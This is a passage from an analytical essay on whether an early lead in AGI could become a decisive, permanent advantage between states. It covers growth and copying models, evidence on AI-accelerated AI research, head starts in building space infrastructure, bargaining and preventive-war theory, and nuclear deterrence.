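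Davidson expects AGI to spread in the same way unless a government works hard to stop it. AGI would supply mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labor, and most of those are outside whichever country leads. American AI systems might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories. If several American companies competed for that business, the German firms might keep most of the profit, and either way the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make and that would increase American output. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do this, as might a bloc of allies that extended today's export controls on chips to keep AGI from authoritarian rivals.

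The size of the leader's advantage depends heavily on how quickly the rival can copy it. Suppose the rival's economy is always as large as the leader's was *L* years ago. If the leader's economy doubles every *T* years, it is 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> times as large as the rival's.

| Time the leader takes to double | Leader's advantage over a rival six months behind | Leader's advantage over a rival two years behind |
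|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 4,096 times |

A two-year lag hardly matters at today's growth rates, but it would give the leader an overwhelming advantage if economies doubled every two months. The diffusion of technology therefore protects the rival only if copying speeds up along with growth.

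Some doubt that a rival could copy new technology fast enough to keep pace. They point out that human engineers need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it, however fast the leader's AI designed it. If technology advanced at a hundred times its normal rate, a six-month lag would equal fifty years of ordinary progress. Spying would also become harder once AI systems did the research and few people knew the secrets. However, the rival would have its own AI, and copying a finished product should be easier to speed up than inventing one. But if AI were improving rapidly, a system six months out of date might be far too weak to help the rival catch up.

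A rival's chance of catching up therefore depends largely on whether rapid software progress ends before industry has grown very much. If software improves enormously within a year and then levels off, the rival could acquire comparable AI while most of the factories and robots have yet to be built. If software is still improving rapidly while industry expands, the leader could already own most of the world's useful machinery by the time the rival catches up in software.

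The same calculation gives a rough idea of whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that a company has a nine-month monopoly on the best AI and starts with $1 trillion of physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because software might improve a lot before the industrial race began.

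Another objection is that a bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this may prefer that nobody starts. Davidson's most convincing replies are that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away. He also suggests that AI might help the members make a binding promise never to split. But if it could, it might also help the bloc and its rivals make binding promises to each other.

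### A model of widening and closing gaps

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) explicitly modelled the opposing effects of economic feedback and copying on an early lead in AGI. He used two blocs, a leader and a follower, and asked when the lead would shrink and when it would keep growing. He calls a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening the lead a decisive economic advantage.

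The model has three main gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, *x*, measures how good each bloc's technology is, and the deployment gap, *z*, how widely its economy uses AI. The hardware gap, *h*, covers the chips, data centres and energy that limit this use. All the gaps are logarithms, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means that the leader is twice as far along, and 4.6 means a hundred times. Once any temporary head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

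d*x*/d*t* = λ<sub>x</sub>*x* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ<sub>z</sub>*z*

d*h*/d*t* = μ*y* + λ<sub>h</sub>*h*

Each λ gives the effect of a gap on its own growth. λ<sub>x</sub> is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ is how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The income gap is *y*, and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, *y* equals *x* + *z*. If investment responds slowly, a fourth gap, in ordinary capital, opens after a delay. Scarce hardware limits deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

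With plentiful hardware, a lead fades only if both of these conditions hold:

λ<sub>x</sub> + λ<sub>z</sub> < 0 and λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> > βρ.

Suppose copying and market saturation would each close one of the two gaps at 20% a year, so λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, and the lead grows even though each gap would close on its own. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel, in which using AI improves it and better AI gets more use.

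Scarce hardware makes the flywheel weaker but opens another path. The leader can spend its extra income on hardware, run more AI, learn more and earn more. With fast investment, this loop widens the lead when

βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ).

If λ<sub>h</sub> is also −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.03. With a learning strength of 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.015, so the lead now fades. With a strength of 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.035, so the lead grows.

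Sytsma assumes that λ<sub>z</sub> is always negative, so if λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, the product λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> is negative and cannot exceed βρ. Within the ranges he chose, every case with self-reinforcing AI progress ends in divergence, even when hardware is scarce, and the other parameters affect only how fast it happens.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with fast or slow investment, and ran each of the eight combinations 500 times over 20 simulated years. He counted a lead as extreme if the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. If their incomes start equal, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to reach that ratio.

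Between 20% and 24% of runs converged, whatever the head start. The share that reached a hundredfold gap depended more on the circumstances:

| Head start | Hundredfold gap with fast investment | Hundredfold gap with slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start thus made the gap more extreme but had little effect on whether it widened. In the remaining runs the gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold. In most of them it cannot have been large, because the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. So a regime that is decisive in Sytsma's sense can still leave the follower a lot of time.

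Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) involved self-reinforcing AI progress. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the others and the flywheel for two. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

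These shares reflect the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. He drew λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in about 62% of draws. Every run with a positive λ<sub>x</sub> diverges, so most of the divergence in his results follows from the range he chose for λ<sub>x</sub>. Slightly more than half of the remaining runs converged. If he had drawn λ<sub>x</sub> from −0.30 to 0.10 and changed nothing else, roughly 40% of all runs would have converged instead of about 20%.

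The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software improve about four times as fast. He assumed that half of this improvement mattered for the economy's technology and that the leader would keep a quarter of its advantage after others had copied the rest. The result is how much the technology gap would grow each year. In the model, however, λ<sub>x</sub> multiplies the existing gap, so the two match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

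Other simplifications affect the results. In the model, the two blocs have no allies and do not trade goods. AGI can replace human labour perfectly and always does what its owners intend. The follower's ability to copy does not improve as the gap grows, although a large gap leaves more to copy. Sytsma notes that if it did improve, some leads that grow without limit in his model would stop growing at a very large but finite size. He also stresses that an income gap is not the same as military power.

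### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still change the outcome once the leader's income was five times its own. The more forceful of two policies, which he calls full-stack denial, combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and its construction of new infrastructure. The other, ecosystem containment, tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy, at full strength, prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

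| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed against self-reinforcing progress, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of only 1.3 years. Starting strong denial much earlier raised its success rate to about a quarter. When progress was not self-reinforcing, denial two-thirds as strong succeeded in 67.5% of cases.

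The contrast depends partly on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial reduces λ<sub>x</sub> by 0.06. When λ<sub>x</sub> can be as high as 0.50, that rarely makes it negative, so the lead usually keeps growing. A policy that took away most of the leader's computing power would do more, but a follower with a fifth of the leader's income may have no peaceful way to impose one. It may be unable to impose even the policies in the model. The United States can restrict chip exports to China because it and its allies control much of the supply chain, and a bloc that has fallen far behind would probably lack such control.

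### Is AI progress reinforcing itself?

Evidence about the sign of λ<sub>x</sub> is more useful than further simulations because so much depends on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided some in a November 2026 report on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

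Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

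When progress is faster, the same delay leaves a developer further behind in capability. If progress is now twice as fast, a developer six months behind is as far behind as one that used to be a year behind. But this does not show that λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, which would require AI to help the leader more than it helps those following. When METR included models from all developers, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. That might mean Anthropic was increasing its lead over its competitors. METR also suggested other explanations, including that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

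The public also cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers, which makes the redactions a small example of a leader trying to slow diffusion. Because of the redactions, a foreign government also has much less evidence than METR had for judging how fast Anthropic is moving.

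Even people with good access can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already met its own definition of dramatic acceleration. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

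A doubling of speed is not yet evidence that the speed will keep doubling. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Bot Mutiny reports that researchers saw signs that it soon might. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on several measures, around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that the same acceleration may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

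The pace also depends partly on what the developers decide. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the labs could be less than a year from AI that fully drives its own improvement, but notes that they could choose to stop or be stopped by others. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, while METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. None of this evidence concerns factories, launch sites or armies. Even very fast progress in AI research would change the balance of power between states only after someone put the results to use.

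### Turning a lead into a permanent one

A lead based on technology alone should eventually disappear, because the leader stops growing once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, and others then catch up. Davidson's second argument, mentioned earlier, is that a leader could make its lead permanent by taking space resources before its rivals caught up. He adds that a country that controlled the solar system might plausibly secure everything beyond it.

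If a leader tried to take a larger share of the solar system than it had of world output, other countries might resist for fear of being dominated, although Davidson suggests that the leader might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. The usual argument that a leader could take more is based on how a Dyson swarm would grow. The first collectors would power the mining of material for more collectors, so almost all of the construction would happen near the end. In Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 plan to build a swarm with material from Mercury, mining lasts 31 years but yields 99% of the material in the last four, so the project would look almost negligible for the first 27.

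A small early delay could therefore be expensive to make up. In a calculation based on a similar plan, the first mover's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years. A rival that began four years later would have to invest 80 times the first mover's initial investment to catch up immediately, or $40 billion if the first mover had started with $500 million.

Such a delay need not be decisive if the first mover starts small, because a great power could find the $40 billion needed to catch up. If the first mover had started with $50 billion, catching up would cost $4 trillion, and no country could build and launch that much equipment quickly at any price. The growth of the advantage also slows. In the same calculation, the collecting area roughly triples each year for four years, then less than doubles in the fifth, when it reaches about 150 times its original size.

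The final division of sunlight again depends on how long the delay is compared with the doubling time. Suppose two sides expand at the same steady rate until no sunlight is left to claim, and one starts a year earlier. The side that starts first ends up with 53% of the sunlight if a swarm takes five years to double, 67% if it doubles every year, and more than 99.9% if it doubles every month. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years to build a collector. Enthusiasts for the idea think that robots after AGI might need only days or weeks, in which case a year's head start would secure almost all the sunlight.

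Power might shift long before the swarm was complete. A thousandth of a full swarm, still ten doublings from completion, would intercept about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> watts. That is 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth and roughly 19 billion times the rate at which humanity now uses energy. Its owner might already be strong enough to decide who got the other 99.9% of the Sun's light.

Rivals might not recognise this in time. Thin collectors facing edge-on to Earth would be hard to see, and an early swarm could pass for the power supply of an asteroid mine. Those who raise this possibility doubt that the secrecy would last. Critics think secrecy is implausible from the start, because the technology for mining and manufacturing in deep space barely exists, and developing it would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide. They also doubt that energy collected around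 the Sun would easily give its owner power over Earth, since the owner would have to transmit the energy across interplanetary distances and protect its machines from radiation.

Sharing the Sun's energy might also be unstable. One side could place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rival's. The rival would then have a reason to move its own collectors closer still, and this could continue until heat destroyed the equipment. The side with the more heat-resistant design might win even if it started later.

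The head-start argument also depends on rivals waiting while one country expands. A seed factory of a billion kilograms would have to double about 48 times to match the mass of Mercury, which would take four years if it doubled every month. But any country able to build such a factory in space could presumably build self-copying industry on Earth as well. All the countries with that technology would then race to expand rather than wait a year while a rival's economy doubled twelve times. On this view, a long head start among capable rivals is unlikely, because growth fast enough to make it decisive would also give each of them a reason to hurry.

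Growth on Earth might also make one country dominant before anyone built a swarm. Earth's economy could grow by many orders of magnitude before it used all the energy and material here, and if growth feeds on itself, that could be enough to put one side far ahead. Defenders of the head-start argument reply that a weaker country might overtake the leader by putting an unusually large part of its economy into space while the leader concentrated on Earth. That is possible, but only if the leader left the weaker country's launches alone. If growth on Earth does come first, taking the solar system would only make an existing dominance permanent, and a declining power that waited until the first collectors appeared around the Sun would be too late to prevent it.

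## When the weaker side can no longer contest the division

How long a declining power can wait depends on what it could still gain by fighting. In the bargaining models, a threat of war is credible only if the side making it would rather fight than give in. Once the declining power's expected value from war is no longer positive, it can no longer contest the division, and the stronger side doesn't have to concede anything.

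### Where the threshold lies

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and war would cost the weaker side 2. A 20% chance of winning is worth 2, no more than the war would cost, so the weaker side can't credibly threaten to fight once the leader's chance of winning reaches 80%. In general, the threat stops being credible when the leader's chance of winning reaches 1 − *c*/*V*, where *c* is the weaker side's cost of war and *V* is the value of the prize.

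If each side's chance of winning equals its share of output, the two economies that started at 60 and 40 in the growth example reach this point after about 13.9 years. The leader's output is then 360 and its rival's is 90, more than twice its starting level, and the leader's runaway growth is still almost three years away. A country could therefore lose its ability to contest the division of the solar system while its people were growing richer and before anyone had built much there.

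Economic output is only a rough guide to who would win a war. The United States was far richer than North Vietnam and the Taliban and defeated neither. But the North Vietnamese and the Taliban were defending their own country, which neither side would be doing in a war over the asteroid belt.

A very large prize in space lets the weaker side credibly threaten war for longer, provided that the costs of war do not grow with the prize. If the prize were worth 100 and war still cost 2, the rival could contest the division until the leader's chance of winning reached 98%, about two months before runaway growth. If the prize were still worth 10 but war cost 4, the rival could not contest the division even at the start.

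Who would have to start the war also matters. At the threshold, the leader's war value is 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. If its rival already held the resources, the leader would have to attack to get them, and it might let the rival keep as much as 4 to avoid a fight. But nobody holds the asteroids, so the leader can start collecting them, and its rival must then choose between attacking and going without.

A division that a rival cannot contest now may still be reversible. If the rival copies the leader's technology and its chance of winning recovers to 30%, it can again credibly threaten to fight. But by then the leader may own most of the material the rival would need to recover.

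### The years of danger

A side that would lose by fighting has no reason to start a preventive war, so the danger comes before the weaker side reaches that point. It begins when the weaker side foresees the shift in power and the leader can no longer offer it enough each year to make waiting worthwhile.

The growth example shows roughly when that happens. Suppose the disputed resources yield one unit a year and δ is 0.99, so the whole stream is worth 100. War costs each side 20, still a fifth of the prize. As in Fearon's model, the leader can offer its rival at most this year's unit and will later leave the rival only its war value.

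| Year | Rival's chance of winning | Value to the rival of war now | Most it can expect from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 30.8% | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 26.4% | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| 13 | 23.4% | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 19.5% | −0.5 | 1.0 |

For the first five years, the leader can prevent an attack by offering the rival concessions. From year 5, the rival does better to attack than to wait, and its incentive to attack grows as the shift in power speeds up. This incentive peaks in year 13 and is gone by year 14.

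These dates assume that the leader bargains as hard as it can. If the rival could count on keeping everything saved by avoiding war, it would never attack in this example. But the leader would then have to keep sharing after the rival's threat was no longer effective, when the leader could take unclaimed resources without a fight.

The rival must also notice what is happening. New factories and launch sites would be easy to see, but better AI for analysing intelligence might leave no visible trace. A government that could not tell where the threshold lay might attack years too early or miss its chance. Peaceful countermeasures might stop working at about the same time, since the denial policies in Sytsma's simulations usually failed against self-reinforcing AI progress once the leader's income was five times its rival's.

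### Punishing without winning

So far we have assumed that force is useful only to a side with some chance of winning. A state with nuclear weapons that would lose a war could still destroy the winner's cities. This threat might keep the weaker side's bargaining position from falling below some minimum, however far its economy fell behind.

Fearon defends this view in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even massive growth from AGI would not meaningfully help a country take territory from a nuclear-armed adversary. If he is right, shares of output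 are a poor measure of what nuclear powers can demand from each other.

He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the bids are risks of nuclear war and the side willing to run the greater risk wins.

A weaker side can prevail over a stronger one if it has more at stake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nuclear war would leave each side 100 points worse off than getting its way. A side that would lose 90 points by giving in will accept up to a 90% risk of war to avoid doing so, while a side that would lose 10 will accept up to 10%. If a leader tries to conquer its rival, the rival might have 90 points at stake and the leader only 10. The rival will then accept a higher risk of war than the leader, whatever the size of their economies.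 In a real crisis, neither side would know the other's limit, and both might take too much risk.

A threat of nuclear retaliation can be credible even though it fails the standard set out above, since a state that has already lost everything gains nothing by launching its missiles. A state can raise the risk of war in steps, without ever having to choose war outright, and it can arrange its retaliation in advance. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

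### Could AI remove the threat of retaliation?

The floor lasts only as long as the weaker side can retaliate after an attack, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. To remove it, an attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy every silo before its missiles left, and intercept any missiles that were still launched.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the main obstacle to missile defense has been cost rather than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side that relies on interceptors will run out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the attacker would run out first. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because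 so much of the price of aerospace equipment pays for design, testing and paperwork. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

At those prices, a leader might fill low orbits with radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving submarines, and with laser satellites that can find submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines. The radar satellites would also find mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. Pimpale adds that accurate missiles with small warheads might reduce the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken a moral restraint on launching it.

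Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who made the case against in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, went through these proposals in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one submarine would fail. The United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

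The weaker side would also respond, often cheaply. It could hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, all without advanced AI. These measures partly answer Pimpale's argument about cost, because even a leader with cheap interceptors and satellites might have to spend far more on checking each decoy than its rival spent on making it.

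Even perfect missile defence would stop only missiles, and Fearon points out that a state could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory or hide them on the seabed. He also doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance that an attack would succeed when it involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. If a US president attacked because advisers claimed to know where every Chinese warhead was, and they were wrong, China could destroy American cities.

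Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are simple machines by modern standards and are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. If AGI began to threaten them, their owners could let more officers order a launch or build automatic systems like Dead Hand. A desperate state could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on remote land and ruin the climate for everyone, which missile defence could not prevent. All these measures would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

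The sceptics are convincing about a rival that has time to respond, but less so about one that does not. Winter-Levy agrees that much depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than other states can adapt. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. That never came close to making a disarming strike possible, but an economy that doubled every few months could do in a year what once took decades. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, concludes that nuclear weapons will probably only buy time for a state without a comparable AI base.

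The leader may not need a perfect strike either. American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Many academics disagree, holding that if even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal survived and hit its targets, the damage to the United States would be so terrible that destroying the other nine-tenths would hardly matter.

If the policy is right, a better first strike would lower the floor gradually. Suppose the leader could reduce its loss from nuclear war from 100 to 20. For a stake of 10, it would then accept a 50% risk of war instead of 10%. It would still lose the auction to a rival that would accept a 90% risk to defend its survival, but it would win many contests over smaller stakes that it would previously have lost.

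Nearly everyone would still live on Earth when rivals were first dividing the solar system, so retaliation would probably still matter. Some commentators argue that it would hardly matter to a country with most of its industry and many of its people in space, which may be true eventually.

For a nuclear-armed rival, then, the danger need not end in year 14 of the growth example. The rival might have no hope of winning a war by then, but it could still use the risk of one to resist. It would lose that ability only when it could no longer retaliate, and it might feel the same pressure to act before then.

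### Would anyone risk nuclear war over asteroids?

Nuclear threats work best when a state is defending itself. America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake to risk a Russian counterstrike. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon accepts that a state with better weapons might take marginal territory from a nuclear power.

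Unclaimed asteroids look even less worth fighting over, since taking them displaces nobody. One participant in a forum debate about space resources argued on these grounds that a superpower would probably not start a nuclear war merely to stop its rival from taking them, and that the rival would know this and ignore the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly finds it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". The paper is referring to AI development, but mining an asteroid looks at least as harmless.

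Suppose the disputed resources in the auction are worth 10 to each side. Each side will then accept up to a 10% risk of war, so the weaker side no longer has the advantage it had when defending its survival. The leader can do even better by taking the resources a little at a time. Each asteroid worth 0.1 justifies a risk of no more than 0.1%. As in Fearon's 1996 model of territory, each slice is too small to be worth a war.

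Another participant replied that the weaker side would mainly fear what the leader could later do with the resources. With enough of them, the leader might be able to dominate its rival and threaten what the rival already owned. On this view, the closest comparison is missile defence. A state may have good reason to threaten war over a rival's missile shield, even though the shield harms nobody by itself, because the state can no longer defend itself once the shield is complete.

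If the rival thinks that letting the leader expand would bring a 50% chance of later conquest, its stake rises from 10 to 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55. The rival can then outbid a leader that wants only the asteroids. A leader that expected to gain dominance as well would also bid more.

The rival would probably be less certain than that. Patell and Guest, writing about American AI, note that an adversary may doubt whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. If the rival puts the chance of each at a half, assuming the earlier ones hold, it puts the chance of conquest at one in eight, and its stake is only about 21. The strength of its threat therefore depends heavily on guesses about technology and intentions that the leader will dispute.

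The threat would also be easier to believe if it began with the leader's machines rather than its cities. The weaker side could disable the machines while they were under construction and go further only if the leader carried on. Because the machines would be uncrewed, the leader might find it hard to justify nuclear retaliation for their loss. But the leader could make such attacks more dangerous by placing crews or military equipment nearby.

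The strength of the reply depends on what the leader is building. Cheap launches and factories in orbit would help with mining, but the leader could also use them to put thousands of interceptors above the rival's missile fields. The rival could reasonably treat a large industrial base near Earth as a threat to its deterrent. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba, close to its coast. The rival would have a much weaker case for risking war over a probe bound for another star.

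### Survival and a share of space

A nuclear deterrent could thus protect a country's survival without giving it any part of the solar system beyond Earth. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that, if nuclear deterrence holds, a United States that lost the AI race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

A nuclear power confined to its own territory could be perfectly safe and still have less than a billionth of the solar system's energy, far short of a fair share. It would not necessarily be poor, and whether its leaders would think a fair share worth a war would depend on their values as much as their power.

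The weaker side's nuclear deterrent might still win it a share of space resources. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* advises middle powers to keep a second-strike capability as later leverage rather than for use. A leader with most of the Sun's energy might gladly give up a thousandth of it to stop living under a nuclear threat, and that would be far more energy than its rival could collect on Earth. But the leader would have little reason to make this concession if it expected to disarm its rival soon. If the rival also expected to be disarmed, it would have to get its share, or fight for it, while its missiles still worked.

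## Would the weaker side really attack?

In the examples so far, power shifts whether or not anyone chooses it. Real governments usually cause such shifts by deciding to build something, and they may decide against it if they expect building to provoke an attack. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro based a model of preventive war on this decision. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth. A declining side can then prevent the shift by threatening to attack, if it would notice the investment in time.

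### Arming in secret

In the model, one state decides whether to invest in weapons that will make it stronger one period later. Its rival gets some information, possibly poor, about that decision, and then either makes an offer or attacks before the weapons are ready. The logic is easier to see in a simpler version without the offers. Suppose a weapons programme uses 8 units of resources and, if it succeeds, transfers 40 units from the rival to the state that arms. If the rival attacks, any programme ends, the rival loses 10 units and the other state loses 40.

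If the rival lost more than 40 by attacking, it would tolerate the programme, and power would shift without a war. If it lost only 10, it would rather attack than lose 40 by letting the programme continue, so its threat is credible. If the rival could always see a programme, the other state would never start one. Debs and Monteiro likewise proved that, in their full model, there is no war when investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of war deters any shift in power large enough to provoke it.

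Now suppose the rival would detect only 20% of programmes. If it never attacked without evidence, the other state would arm and would succeed four times out of five. So in equilibrium, the rival attacks two times in three when it has seen nothing, which is just often enough to make arming no better than not arming. The rival loses 10 by attacking and would lose 40 if a programme succeeded, so it is willing to attack without evidence only if it puts the chance of a hidden programme at 25% or more. In equilibrium the chance is exactly 25%, so three out of four attacks without evidence hit a state that was not arming. If the rival could detect more than 40% of programmes, the other state would never arm and the rival would never attack.

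Mistaken attacks are more common when the attacker loses less by attacking. If the rival lost 4 instead of 10 by attacking, a 10% chance of a hidden programme would be enough to justify an attack, and nine out of ten attacks made on that suspicion would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro found more generally that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming.

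Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. A RAND study recounts that after the attacks of September 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries first. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but they could not rule one out. The American government thought that an Iraqi bomb would be a disaster and that a war would be quick and its toll low, so even a small chance of a hidden programme seemed enough to justify attacking. Iraq had in fact ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The government had also badly underestimated the toll of the war, which killed almost 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis. The case is an illustration of the model but a weak test of it, because the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein.

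A state would be harder to deter from building AGI than from building a bomb, because AGI would also make it richer. Suppose that the programme in the example costs nothing and yields a further 10 if it succeeds. The rival would then have to detect 56% of programmes, up from 40%, to deter the other state. Launch sites are much easier to see than software, so the rival could detect more space programmes than AI programmes. If the model is right, threats are more likely to deter a state from building industry in space than from building AI, and an attack made only on suspicion is more likely to be over AI.

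### What states have done

Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, argued in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons, but the government never tried to do so.

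The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, partly because an attack would have brought heavy losses and might not have worked. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later. In May 1949, a committee under General Hubert Harmon advised the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. The US government also thought it had more time. In September 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested one on 29 August.

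Public calls for preventive war grew louder after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, while it still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. The air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he was ready to bomb the Soviet nuclear sites. President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. A bargaining model can include such moral objections as a reason not to attack, but it can't predict how strong they will be.

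American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, and Soviet officials did in 1969, but both governments decided against it. Nine countries have built nuclear weapons since the United States did, and no preventive war stopped any of them. But that record understates the effect of threats, because it leaves out any country that gave up its plans for fear of an attack.

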